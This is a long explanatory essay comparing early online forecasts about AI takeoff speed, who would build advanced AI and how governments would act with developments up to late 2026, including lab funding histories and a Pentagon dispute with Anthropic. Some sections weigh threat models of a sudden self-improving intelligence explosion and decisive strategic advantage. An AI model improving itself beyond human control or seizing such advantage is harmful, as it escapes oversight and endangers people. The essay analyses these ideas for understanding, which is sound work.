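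The two companies' $105 billion in revenue is only about a third of 1 percent of a US economy of roughly $30 trillion. The next table shows what would happen if that revenue tripled every year. The calculation counts all the revenue as new output and holds the rest of the economy constant, neither of which is realistic.

| Years from now | Combined revenue | Growth in US output that year |
|---|---|---|
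| 1 | $315 billion | 0.7% |
| 2 | $945 billion | 2.1% |
| 3 | $2.8 trillion | 6.1% |
| 4 | $8.5 trillion | 17% |
| 5 | $25.5 trillion | 44% |

National output would look unremarkable for the first two years. On these numbers, the first four-year doubling would end almost exactly when the first one-year doubling began, so Christiano's test could give either result. Smooth growth in a small industry can therefore look sudden in the economy as a whole, and ordinary growth in 2026 doesn't show which side is right.

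Revenue and investment are better evidence, and they support Christiano's view. In the 2021 chat, Yudkowsky compared GPT-3 to a self-driving car that handles 99 percent of situations and is "economically almost worthless". He expected the economy to have little use for AI that wasn't quite complete, partly because regulation and other obstacles would keep it out. Cotra replied that large gains could come in industries that regulators mostly left alone, such as software. Customers have since paid tens of billions of dollars for incomplete AI, and Epoch AI links the acceleration in 2026 to programming agents.

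Yudkowsky's point about incomplete systems still helps explain why the wider effects are so small. Epoch AI tested models on its staff's regular work, such as graphic design and planning research projects, and the best two scored 65 percent on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). In a later test of six models, including the newest from OpenAI and Anthropic, none met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, according to Hong's 2026 article *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

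### Whether a sudden takeoff could still come

Someone who still expects a sudden takeoff can argue that it hasn't started, because no system so far has been able to keep improving itself without people. On this view, the years since 2020 show only what happens before AI reaches that level. The growth equation allows for this, since slow and explosive growth can look alike for a long time. The 2026 results in mathematics also show that an ability can go from rare to common within months once models are good enough.

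This defence is reasonable, but it weakens the theory, because Yudkowsky's early followers expected little warning and there has been a great deal. The defence also becomes untestable if its supporters can always move the threshold. The most definite threshold Yudkowsky gave was an AI that could write its own textbook of AI theory.

A four-year doubling of world output would be strong evidence against a sudden takeoff, but it might come very late. AI companies could provide an earlier test. Suppose AI came to lead nearly all of a company's research, including the choice of what to study, and people contributed little beyond approval. If the company's progress then rose from twice the old rate to three or four times over the next couple of years, AI would be improving itself without causing an explosion. Supporters of the explosion theory could blame a shortage of chips for experiments, perhaps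 correctly, but they would be conceding Christiano's point that physical and economic limits set the pace. If progress instead rose from twice the old rate to a hundred times within a few months, Yudkowsky would have been right about the part of his forecast that mattered most to him.

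## Who was expected to build AI, and who did

In his debate with Hanson, Yudkowsky borrowed the phrase "a brain in a box in a basement" to describe how he and his colleagues usually pictured the start of a takeoff. They imagined a team much like the AGI projects of the day combining some deep new insights with published research, working in a basement for a while, and producing an AI smart enough to reprogram itself. Ben Garfinkel quotes the passage in *On Deference and Yudkowsky's AI Risk Estimates* (2022), a deliberately one-sided collection of Yudkowsky's weaker forecasts.

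Other people on the forums expected an academic or hobbyist project, a large company or a government to build AI. Who built it mattered a great deal to anyone who believed in a local takeoff. Yudkowsky wrote in 2013 that the preferences of the first strongly self-improving AI could largely determine what happened to the world afterwards, so he wanted the right people to build it.

### The Singularity Institute's plan

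Yudkowsky's first plan called for many contributors rather than a small team. In *The Plan to Singularity*, Yudkowsky (1999) argued that a mind was too complex for any one project with a realistic budget to build. He wanted volunteers to write the core program in the open, as they had written the Linux operating system, and businesses to build an industry around it. The first product would be AI that helped programmers find bugs and write software more cheaply. Profits would then attract more companies, which would improve the AI further.

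After the Singularity Institute opened in July 2000, he added a note dropping most of this plan. He now thought he understood seed AI well enough for a private research team to build one with fewer resources, and he kept the industry as a fallback. The original plan was much closer to what happened, since programming tools have become one of the main ways AI companies make money. He deserves little credit for a view he abandoned so quickly, but he had been right that a small project couldn't afford the work.

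The Institute's website stated the new plan in October 2000. The satirical post *is rushing friendly ai our best hope of preventing grey goo* quotes the Institute as rejecting the idea that general intelligence would appear "if we simply add enough data or computing power". Its staff planned to work out each part of a mind until they had a complete blueprint. They expected their AI to surpass humans "probably around 2008 or 2010", depending heavily on funding.

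The Singularity Institute also wanted a better programming language. *Goals of Flare* (2001) describes one in which a program could inspect and rewrite its own code. An AI could change one of its own functions, check that the change broke no stated rule, and time the result to see whether it was faster. Yudkowsky announced the launch that July in *Fwd* (2001), a forwarded email, and a programmer named Dmitriy Myshkin was in charge. The Institute later dropped Flare because Yudkowsky decided it was the wrong problem to work on. Flare had never been central, since the Institute's own document estimated that perhaps 97 percent of the work of self-improving AI was in cognitive science rather than programming languages.

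In "So You Want to be a Seed AI Programmer", an essay from the early 2000s, Yudkowsky described a trade-off between the depth of a project's theory, the time it took, and the number and ability of the people it needed. He wrote that because his theory was deep, the project might need only a few people, but they would have to be brilliant. He said he knew people who had understood his published work on the first try but still weren't good enough.

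Some LessWrong members later found it funny that an essay with such standards also said the team would probably write in Java, an ordinary business language. Yudkowsky explained that he had expected a much larger program in those days. The Institute learned that the standards had deterred more than one very capable person, who never got in touch for fear of not being good enough.

The Institute raised money slowly. In February 2006 it finished a fundraising drive in which Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, matched other people's donations, according to *Singularity Institute* (2011), a copy of its Wikipedia entry. The money was for more staff and a conference at Stanford, which were modest plans for an organisation that hoped to finish a superhuman AI within about four years. The next year's drive, also backed by Thiel, had a target of $400,000 in matched donations, and Boing Boing's *Singularity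 Institute raising money for "stable self-improving systems"* (2007) reported that it would pay for long-term research on safe self-improving systems.

By 2011 the Institute no longer planned to build an AI soon. Karnofsky (2011) interviewed its staff for the charity evaluator GiveWell and published his notes. The Institute was spending about $500,000 a year and had received $500,000 to $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel. The staff said that building a safe AI could cost several million dollars a year once the Institute had the right theory and team.

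Karnofsky suggested that if the staff really had unusual insights, they could sell something harmless along the way, such as speech recognition or translation software, to earn money and show outsiders that they were as good as they thought. The staff replied that publishing anything generally useful for AGI might help somebody else build a dangerous AGI first. This was consistent with their beliefs, but it meant that they would never have the income or the computers that later AI companies had. A later plan, *Building toward a Friendly AI team*, still focused on finding exceptional individuals, whom it called "superhero mathematicians".

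### Why a small team seemed enough

Yudkowsky guessed that AI still needed about ten insights. If he was right, a large organisation had no great advantage, because a thousand average researchers might never have the idea that one exceptional person would. One of his defenders on LessWrong argued that anyone could buy programming skill, and that putting the theory into practice would be trivial compared with finding it. He thought the theory would take extremely intelligent people who had studied several fields full time for 15 years.

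The falling price of hardware supported the same conclusion. When the largest supercomputers ran about 10^15 calculations per second, the Russian futurist Alexey Turchin wrote that this might be enough to imitate a brain. He reasoned that in ten years a thousand desktop computers would together be as powerful and cost about a million dollars, which even a small organisation could afford. Yudkowsky joked that the minimum IQ needed to destroy the world drops by one point every eighteen months.

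Turchin's figure is for running a mind that already exists. Training GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 calculations, so his million-dollar machine would have needed

3 × 10^23 ÷ 10^15 = 3 × 10^8 seconds

or nearly ten years. A training run of 10^26 calculations would take it more than 3,000 years. Small groups could indeed afford to run a capable model by the 2020s, and many do so today on rented or even home computers. But they mostly run models that a large company has paid to train.

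Garfinkel thinks the basement picture came from the AI of its time, when people improved a system by writing better code rather than by training it for longer. He also found a gap in Yudkowsky's argument from the genome. Even if a program of fewer than ten million lines could do anything a person can, computing power could still be the main obstacle to building it, because a short program may need an enormous amount of computation before it is useful.

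Alexander Kruel, who posted on LessWrong as XiXiDu and later interviewed AI researchers about their timelines, had raised a similar doubt around 2010. He doubted that anybody could solve AI by thinking about it, and expected the work to require research on the brain, large experiments on supercomputers and perhaps specially designed hardware. He admitted that he was in no position to judge. Apart from the brain research, he described well what the leading companies went on to do.

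### Goertzel's 33 people

Ben Goertzel, who helped popularise the term "artificial general intelligence", had already tried a somewhat larger project at his company Webmind, which had a 45-person AGI research team between 1998 and 2001. By 2010 he was leading OpenCog, an open-source project with a handful of paid staff, and had nearly finished a 900-page book on how to build a human-level AI.

In *what would it take to move rapidly* (2010), Goertzel listed what he needed to build an "AGI toddler", a system with roughly a small child's general abilities that people could then teach. He wanted ten AI programmers, five more for the underlying software, five people for robots, five for a virtual world and eight for everything else. At $130,000 each, the 33 people would cost $4.3 million a year. Computers and an office would bring the total to $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years.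 He thought about half as much might be enough in Brazil or China.

Salaries took up about 86 percent of the budget, and the remaining $700,000 a year had to pay for both the computers and the office. Goertzel believed that the computers of 2010 were powerful enough and that he had the right design, so he mainly needed people to program it.

Goertzel had spoken to investors who could afford to fund his work, but they tended to ask an AI expert at the local university, who would tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. He hoped for an "AGI Sputnik", a demonstration striking enough to attract funding. ChatGPT had roughly that effect twelve years later. One reader was glad that Goertzel had no funding, because nobody yet knew how to make such a system safe.

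Goertzel could argue that his 2010 plan for a toddler-level AGI was never fairly tested. His new venture, SingularityNET, raised about $36 million in 2017 by selling digital tokens, and it did not produce such an AGI. But it was building a marketplace for AI services as well as doing AGI research, so it was a poor test of the plan.

### The people who expected a large organisation

Hanson expected AI to come from many companies with paying customers. In a LessWrong discussion about recruiting for the Singularity Institute, one commenter concluded that Google was "substantially more likely" than the Institute to build a general AI first. The discussion took place before January 2013, when the Institute changed its name. A joke in it about Google censoring the internet for China suggests that it was before March 2010, when Google stopped doing so.

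The commenter reasoned that Google would have to decide to work on AGI, put together a capable team and then succeed. The Institute had already made that decision, but Google could choose from the best young programmers, let them follow their own interests and had a record of finishing ambitious projects. Another commenter doubted that Google would ever start, because tenured professors were also free to work on AGI and hardly any did. The first commenter had very low confidence in the argument and expected readers to vote it down.

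In the February 2011 interview, the Institute's staff told Karnofsky that "Google's AGI team" had hired a friend of the community and might hire another. They offered this as a small sign that outsiders took their ideas seriously. If they believed Google had such a team, they should also have wondered whether a few people with half a million dollars a year were likely to build AGI first.

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom deliberately left open who would build AI. He thought brain emulation would need a big, well-funded programme, but that AI might come from a large project, a small group or even a lone hacker. In his view, the necessary ideas could build up over decades in the wider scientific community, and one person might then supply the last one. He also discussed whether governments would take over a promising project.

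Small groups did make some of the advances. Alex Krizhevsky trained the network that won the 2012 ImageNet contest on two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house. This is about as close as the history of AI comes to a breakthrough in a basement, but it did not set off an intelligence explosion. He and his two colleagues from the University of Toronto formed a company, which Google bought within months for $44 million. The eight researchers who devised the Transformer used Google's computers. Both groups published their methods, so others could use them.

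Hobbyists also had a fair chance to build AI. In July 2020, volunteers on the chat service Discord formed EleutherAI to copy GPT-3 and give the result away. They understood the method well enough but depended on companies to lend them computers. In February 2022, nearly two years after GPT-3 came out, they released a model about a ninth of its size.

### How the frontier labs began

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. DeepMind, the oldest of today's labs, began in London in 2010 as a small start-up. Its founders, Shane Legg, Mustafa Suleyman, and the game designer and neuroscientist Demis Hassabis, openly wanted to build AGI. At that point the company looked much like the small team of exceptional people that the forums had expected to build AI. Google bought it in January 2014, reportedly for about $650 million, which gave DeepMind access to far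 more computing power than it could have afforded on its own.

OpenAI started partly as a reaction to that purchase. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that people would almost certainly develop AI anyway and that it would be good for "someone other than Google to do it first". They and others announced OpenAI that December as a nonprofit, with pledges of $1 billion. OpenAI later said it had received only about $130 million in donations.

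OpenAI's founders then changed their minds about the cost. In a 2024 reply to a lawsuit by Musk, the company wrote that it had realised in early 2017 that AGI would take vast amounts of compute costing billions of dollars a year, far more than a nonprofit could raise. In March 2019 it set up a company that could pay investors a limited return, and Microsoft invested $1 billion that July. This was the clearest departure from the expectation that a small team would build AGI, because people who had set out to build it on donations concluded from their own research that they couldn't.

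Anthropic followed in 2021, when Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI, partly over how it handled safety. Anthropic's first funding round raised $124 million, about five times what Goertzel had asked for, but that was soon a small sum for a frontier lab.

### The cost of competing

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to Fortune's report on its November securities filing. That is about $7.7 million an hour, which gives some idea of how far early budgets fell below the eventual cost of the work.

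| Sum | Amount | Time Anthropic took to bring in as much |
|---|---|---|
| The Singularity Institute's spending in a year, 2011 | $500,000 | 4 minutes |
| Goertzel's five-year plan, 2010 | $25 million | 3 hours |
| Donations to OpenAI's nonprofit | about $130 million | 17 hours |
| Google's purchase of DeepMind, 2014 | about $650 million | 3.5 days |
| Microsoft's first investment in OpenAI, 2019 | $1 billion | 5.4 days |

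Despite this revenue, Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. In 1999, Yudkowsky quoted John McCarthy's joke that AI would take nearly nine scientists of the rank of Einstein, Maxwell and Faraday, plus 0.3 of a Manhattan Project. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in the 1940s, or very roughly $35 billion today. Anthropic's spending commitments of $895 billion, spread over many years, would pay for about 25 Manhattan Projects.

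High costs have left the frontier to a few companies, but none has pulled far ahead. OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad within days of each other. Much cheaper open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are also close. In "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), Sebastian Raschka calculated from benchmark scores that the best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best public closed models on 3 December. The best American one, from Amazon, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI had put the gap in cybersecurity at six to seven months.

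These figures compare released models, and the leading companies have better ones they haven't released, so the true gap is probably larger. It is still much smaller than Yudkowsky expected. Hanson was right that methods would leak and spread, and that many competitors would stay within reach of the leader. He would have been less likely to predict that the leaders would need hundreds of billions of dollars to stay ahead.

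A three-month lead could still be decisive if a takeoff took three weeks. The current gaps between companies show only that none has had such a takeoff so far.

### How the communities helped to create the labs

Members of the forums predicted which organisations would build AI, and some also had ties to the people who founded and funded DeepMind. Legg had worked for Goertzel at Webmind, and the Singularity Institute's Canadian branch gave him a $10,000 prize for his doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence. In 2010 he and Hassabis spoke at the Singularity Summit, the Institute's annual conference, which Thiel had helped to found. Cade Metz reported in *The New York Times* in 2021 that Yudkowsky introduced the pair to Thiel in 2010 at Thiel's house in San Francisco. Thiel's firm became DeepMind's first major investor.

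Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, followed a similar path. The Institute's staff told Karnofsky that Tallinn had spent several days around San Francisco looking for someone with a good rebuttal to their arguments and had found no one. He became a donor, and he and another businessman matched up to $125,000 in gifts to the Institute in a drive that ended in January 2011, as *Tallinn-Evans $125,000 Singularity Challenge* announced. He also invested in DeepMind, and ten years later he led Anthropic's $124 million first round.

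In 2011 Karnofsky told the Institute that he accepted many of its premises but was far from believing it had the right team. He went on to lead Open Philanthropy, which gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017 in return for a board seat that he filled. The foundation disclosed at the time that he was engaged to Daniela Amodei and shared a house with Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, who both worked at OpenAI.

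Christiano, a long-standing LessWrong contributor, was the first author of a 2017 paper on training AI from people's judgements of which of two results is better. Legg and Dario Amodei were among his co-authors. They meant the work as safety research. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a raw language model into ChatGPT, the product that started the commercial race.

In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He credited Yudkowsky with getting many people interested in AGI, helping DeepMind get funded and playing a critical part in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman was probably teasing Yudkowsky, who by then wanted the whole industry to stop, and his claim is hard to believe. Google's own neural network group, Google Brain, started in 2011 without LessWrong's influence, and neither the ImageNet network nor the Transformer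 came from that community. Large companies would very likely have built large language models without the forums, perhaps a few years later and with fewer leaders who talked about extinction.

### Forecasts that help to cause the outcome

This influence makes some of the forums' forecasts harder to score. Suppose that in 2009 one person gave a 30 percent chance that investors would soon fund a company devoted to AGI, and a sceptic gave 10 percent. If investors then funded one, the odds in favour of the first person's view would triple. But if the first person had introduced the founders to their investor, a sceptic who knew about the meeting might have raised the estimate to 25 percent. The odds should then rise by only a fifth (30/25 = 1.2).

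Legg's forecast of human-level AI by about 2028 has the same problem, since he spent the following years trying to build it and may have brought the date forward. But wanting AI was not enough to make it work, as Goertzel and the Institute both found. Legg expected that there would be enough computing power and that the learning algorithms would be found. That expectation could easily have been wrong however hard he tried, so he still deserves most of the credit for it.

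The communities had much less influence over whether larger neural networks would keep improving or how much training would cost, so forecasts about those questions are better tests than forecasts about who would found a lab and when.

By the same reasoning, the failure of the expectation that a small team would build AI is more informative, because its supporters spent years trying to make it come true, with some very able people and several rich donors. The Institute and Goertzel have a fair excuse, since those donors gave them far less than they later gave the labs. OpenAI's founders had a better chance than either, and they gave up on building AI cheaply after little more than a year.

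## What was expected of governments and militaries

People who discussed governments mostly expected a secret state project like the one that built the atomic bomb, an arms race between countries, or officials who paid no attention until it was too late. Many forum members would have been surprised that governments let private companies build the leading AI systems. Governments came up less often than timelines or takeoff speed. When a LessWrong member posted about them in 2013, one reader was glad that the US government was getting more discussion.

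### A second Manhattan Project

The post *Snowdenizing UFAI* appeared soon after Edward Snowden leaked documents about mass surveillance by the National Security Agency. "UFAI" stands for "unfriendly AI", the forums' term for AI whose goals would harm people. The post called the American defence and intelligence community "a top candidate" to create AGI, because it could get massive funding and hire some of the best researchers. That community had already run a giant secret project at the edge of science, the Manhattan Project.

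The writer assumed that such a project would be unsafe and proposed slowing it down by having AI researchers pledge to fight unsafe AGI projects, if necessary by revealing them to the public. The writer cared less about actual leaks than about making managers distrust their staff. After Edward Snowden's leaks, intelligence agencies began requiring two people to open sensitive files together, and rules like that slow everyone down.

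Readers argued much more about the pledge than about whether the government would build AGI. One expected the government to hire researchers who hadn't signed, leaving fewer people on the project who worried about safety. Another thought a leak would only make the government work faster and hide the project better. A third pointed out that about 5 million Americans held high security clearances, yet perhaps 10 or 20 had leaked secrets for ethical reasons in two decades.

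They also discussed how much risk a government would accept. Manhattan Project scientists had checked whether a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. One reader guessed that officials would have stopped only if the chance had reached somewhere between 1 and 10 percent. Another replied that ten governments each taking a 9 percent risk would give a 90 percent chance of extinction. The correct figure for ten independent risks is 1 − 0.91^10, or about 61 percent. Someone else objected that the risks wouldn't add up, because the first superintelligence would stop the other projects.

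People who expected a state project could point to DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its SyNAPSE programme aimed to build a brain-like machine with 10^10 artificial neurons and 10^14 connections that would fit into two litres and use less than a kilowatt. The 2010 blog post *DARPA's 2 liter, 1KW, 10^14 synapse AGI brain* presented the programme as an attempt to build an AGI brain. The blogger thought that memristors, electronic parts that remember how much current has passed through them, might bring human-level AI sooner. The post also listed other DARPA programmes that seemed likely to help, including one for software that could read ordinary text and another for a personal assistant that learned from its user.

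SyNAPSE produced a chip, which IBM announced in 2014. It had a million neurons and 256 million connections, about one 400,000th of the number DARPA wanted. Today's language models run on quite different chips, descended from video game graphics chips. The personal assistant programme had more effect on ordinary life, because it paid for research behind Siri, which Apple bought in the same week as the blog post. DARPA's money therefore advanced AI, but a private company turned the result into a product.

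### The arms race and the lead it might give

In an April 2011 summary of a longer paper, Carl Shulman and Stuart Armstrong made a careful case for expecting an arms race. They worried that an intelligence explosion would speed up all military research, so that a country a few months behind would soon be many generations of technology behind. They worried less about AI weapons, because a country with slightly worse drones could still deter an attack with older weapons, including nuclear ones.

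Simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a country is *L* years ahead when AI makes its research *s* times as fast. Before its rival reaches the same point, it can do

*L* × *s*

years' worth of research at the old rate.

| Lead | Research twice as fast | Research 100 times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 6 months' worth | 25 years' worth |
| 1 year | 2 years' worth | 100 years' worth |
| 4 years | 8 years' worth | 400 years' worth |

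To see what leads were realistic, Shulman and Armstrong looked at when the first five nuclear powers tested a bomb.

| Country | First test | Years after the previous country |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1945 | – |
| Soviet Union | 1949 | 4 |
| Britain | 1952 | 3 |
| France | 1960 | 8 |
| China | 1964 | 4 |

Even these gaps may understate how far ahead a country could get, since Soviet spies had infiltrated the Manhattan Project and British scientists had worked on it. They argued that if an intelligence explosion greatly sped up research, a lead of this size would let the winner disarm its rivals with far less spending and loss of life than it would have taken the United States to keep its nuclear monopoly after 1949. States would therefore have strong reasons to rush, and to take control of any system close to an intelligence explosion.

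The nuclear dates are a questionable guide to AI. Each country had to make its own plutonium or enriched uranium, which took large plants and years of work. Someone who steals an AI model can copy it at once. Shulman and Armstrong knew that the result depended on how quickly the technology spread, and they planned to discuss this in the full paper.

They expected an AI arms race between countries to make accidents more likely, because the winner would get most of the benefits while everyone shared the risk. They thought a treaty would help but would be harder to enforce than a nuclear one. Nuclear inspectors can look for rare materials and large equipment, whereas AI research needs only skilled people and computers. A country that cheated might also become too powerful to punish. One reader asked whether an arms race between companies such as IBM deserved attention too.

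In 2010 the philosopher David Chalmers reported discussing the intelligence explosion with cadets and staff at West Point, the US Army's academy. They considered whether the military might try to prevent advanced AI because of the danger, and the consensus was that it wouldn't, since that would only make a foreign power more likely to build it first. Chalmers summed up the attitude in a talk as a choice between an American singularity and a Chinese one. A LessWrong member who passed this on feared that, if the idea became popular, politicians and generals would encourage people to build AI as fast as possible.

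### Officials who would not notice

Other people doubted that governments would do much. Around the end of 2021, a member of the Effective Altruism Forum wondered why companies could openly say they were building AGI without governments seeming to mind, when a company that announced a private nuclear arsenal would get a very different reception. The writer suggested that officials might have taken the announcements for marketing, or might have been incompetent, but thought that governments could start paying attention quickly, especially in the United States.

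On Hacker News, most commenters thought officials were right to ignore an unrealistic ambition. A commenter on the original post pointed out that governments didn't take SpaceX's plan to colonise Mars very seriously either. Governments did give the company ordinary contracts, and the Pentagon had already begun treating AI companies in much the same way.

### From Project Maven to the 2025 contracts

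In April 2017 Robert Work, the deputy secretary of defence, set up Project Maven to get neural networks into military use within months. Its first job was to analyse video from drones, which produced far more footage than people could watch. Dominic Cummings, the British political strategist, described the project in *On the referendum #31* (2019), quoting at length from an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. Maven began with six people, none of them an AI expert, so they looked for help in industry and universities. After people had labelled more than 150,000 images, analysts began using the first programs against the Islamic State in December 2017.

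Military researchers had developed stealth aircraft and guided weapons largely within the defence industry, but according to the article, "today's best AI tech comes from commercial and academic communities". Many AI experts found Pentagon contracts too slow and painful to bother with. Cummings concluded that bureaucracy had been a bigger obstacle than the technology.

Google was one of the companies that helped with Maven. In 2018 thousands of its employees signed a letter demanding that it leave the project, and some resigned. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles that ruled out building AI for weapons. Maven continued with other suppliers, including the data company Palantir. Google dropped its rule against weapons in February 2025.

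Meanwhile, the US government had begun to restrict other countries' access to AI. On 7 October 2022, nearly eight weeks before ChatGPT was released, it stopped American companies from selling China the most advanced AI chips and much of the equipment for making them, giving China's military use of AI as one of its main reasons. The rules relied on the fact that only a few companies in the world could make the best chips or the machines that produce them, which Shulman and Armstrong hadn't considered. The government tightened the rules in 2023 and later loosened parts of them.

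The idea of a state project then reached official reports. In 2024, a commission that advises Congress on China recommended "a Manhattan Project-like program" to race to advanced AI (Gibbons, 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). In February 2025, the energy secretary, Chris Wright, called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2".

The Pentagon's actual role was more modest. In July 2025 it signed agreements with Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI, as Albon (2025) reported in *Pentagon taps four commercial tech firms to expand military use of AI*. Each was worth up to $200 million, an amount Anthropic took in about every 26 hours by the autumn of 2026. These companies could do without the state's money, whereas the Manhattan Project's scientists had depended on the state for nearly everything.

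Besides selling finished software, the companies agreed to build prototypes for the Pentagon, for uses from logistics to "warfighting", and both sides agreed to share information. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes these agreements, drawing on more than 400 pages of contract papers, many heavily redacted, that *The Intercept* obtained through a lawsuit. The papers also show that the Pentagon wanted a tool from OpenAI with "minimal refusal rates", according to *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (Biddle, 2026).

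### The dispute over permitted uses

Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026) that the company had been the first frontier lab to put its models on the government's classified networks. But Anthropic wanted its contract to rule out using the models for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that kill without human involvement. The Pentagon insisted on being free to use them for "all lawful purposes".

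A military raid worsened relations between Anthropic and the Pentagon. In February 2026 the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the US military had used Claude, through Palantir, in the operation that captured Venezuela's former president Nicolás Maduro. Reuters could not immediately confirm this (*US used Anthropic's Claude during the Venezuela raid, WSJ reports*, 2026). According to Fortune (2026), a Palantir executive took an enquiry about the raid as a sign of disapproval and told the Pentagon. Anthropic denied raising concerns with any partner outside routine technical discussions.

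Officials reportedly threatened to use the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law that lets a president direct private industry for national defence. Kanchwala (2026) reported in *We Cannot In Good Conscience Accede To Their Request* that Amodei still refused to drop the restrictions. At the end of February the government ended its contracts with Anthropic. On 4 March the company received a letter designating it a risk to the military's supply chain. In *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) wrote that the designation affected only customers who used Claude directly in Pentagon contracts, and that Anthropic would sue.

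By then the United States was at war with Iran. *Elon Musk's AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* (2026), an AFP report in the Express Tribune, describes sworn testimony by the Pentagon's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, that Maven's software had enabled US forces to hit 2,000 targets in 96 hours, about one every three minutes. Maven first ran on Claude and was now also using xAI's Grok. In March the government admitted it was still using Claude in the war after ending Anthropic's contracts.

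Stanley's testimony doesn't show how much of the work AI did. The government, which was using the testimony in court to defend an xAI data centre's power supply, also had a reason to stress how useful Grok was. Even Anthropic seems to have known little about how the military used its model. Amodei said in June that he did not know what role Claude had played in a strike that killed 120 children at an Iranian school, according to Stan's *Anthropic CEO doesn't know if Claude hit Iran school* (2026). Anthropic also disclosed that an adversary linked to Iran had used Claude to try to target American naval forces, according to CBS News' *AI makes it "easier than ever" for adversaries to target U.S. military* (2026).

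The courts have disagreed about the designation, which the Pentagon made under two separate laws. In August a federal judge in California ruled against the government on one of them. She found that the government had wanted to make an example of Anthropic for criticising it. ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026) reports that the government won the second case by two votes to one on 25 September. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's restrictions could make it unreliable in military operations. The dissenting judge argued that the law did not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

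Anthropic then asked the full court to rehear the case (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*). In late November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed similar decisions in three major cases since 2018.

The Pentagon began moving its classified work off Claude without waiting for the courts. In September its technology chief, Emil Michael, said it had moved about 90 percent of that work to other companies' models. He also said it had been a mistake to rely on a single model from any company. *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* (Vincent, 2026) quotes another official, who paid for Claude at home and could do in 20 minutes there what took four hours on government systems.

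### How the expectations turned out

The expectation of a secret state project has been wrong so far, though nobody can completely rule out a well-hidden one. The Pentagon spent much of 2026 replacing one commercial model with several others, partly during a war, which would be strange if the government had a better model of its own. Even the Manhattan Project left traces. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and guessed why. A secret AI project at the frontier would have to hide a large number of scarce chips as well as its researchers.

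*Snowdenizing UFAI* was right that a government could afford AGI research. It acknowledged that a corporation might also run an unsafe project, but always used a government as its example. Few people in 2013 imagined that private investors would pay for AI research on the scale they have since.

The arms race forecast has held up better. In 2010, the cadets and staff at West Point described almost exactly the argument that American officials now use against slowing down. The United States has tried to hold China back with chip controls, and each side watches the other's models closely. In September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's outputs (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*). If the agencies are right, distillation has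 helped China catch up much as spying helped the Soviet Union. Reuters reported in November that one American official considered distillation the main reason the gap had narrowed, while people familiar with the Chinese companies called it one factor among several.

Today's race differs from the one in Shulman and Armstrong's summary because companies run most of it and the best public American models lead by only about three months. If AI doubles the speed of research, as METR estimated for Anthropic, that lead equals six months of progress at the old rate, which isn't enough to disarm a nuclear power. But Shulman and Armstrong made their forecast conditional on an intelligence explosion, so today's small gap doesn't refute it.

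These communities were also right to expect a treaty to be difficult, but they overestimated how easily a country could hide its hardware. The huge data centres behind the leading models of 2026 show up in satellite images, and inspectors could count the chips inside.

Most governments could fairly be called indifferent until about 2022. That changed suddenly, as the Effective Altruism Forum writer had thought it might, with the chip controls in October 2022 and a series of hearings and summits in 2023. Nobody can yet say whether this was too late. Officials wanted to stop China from getting powerful AI, whereas forum members mostly feared that nobody would be able to control it. In its dispute with Anthropic, the Pentagon complained that the company had placed too many limits on its model.

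Very few of the older posts described governments as customers and regulators of private labs. The blogger who wrote about DARPA saw the military as a source of money, and the reader who asked about IBM saw that companies might race each other. The *Bulletin* article that Cummings quoted came closest, but Maven already existed by then, so the article was mostly good reporting rather than prediction. None of these writers described a government punishing a company for limiting military use of its technology.

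A belief in sudden takeoff may explain the gap. If AI goes from useless to overwhelming within weeks, a government can seize it or miss it, but has no time to negotiate a contract. Governments would buy AI for years only if it were useful for years before it became decisive. Hanson expected roughly that, with many developers selling to paying customers, and armies are obvious customers. But he wrote much more about the economy than about war, so he deserves only partial credit.

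### Whether a state project is still coming

Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had worked at OpenAI, made the best-known case that the government will take charge of AGI development. In *The Project* (2024), he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. He found it absurd that the United States would let a start-up develop superintelligence, and compared this to letting Uber improvise the atomic bomb.

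His first reason was that no private company could protect its models from Chinese spies, and that without protection America's lead would be worthless. He also thought that superintelligence would be the most powerful weapon, so an elected government, rather than an unelected chief executive, should command it. He expected competing companies to cut corners on safety and regulators to be too slow during an intelligence explosion. He admitted that a government project might not be competent either.

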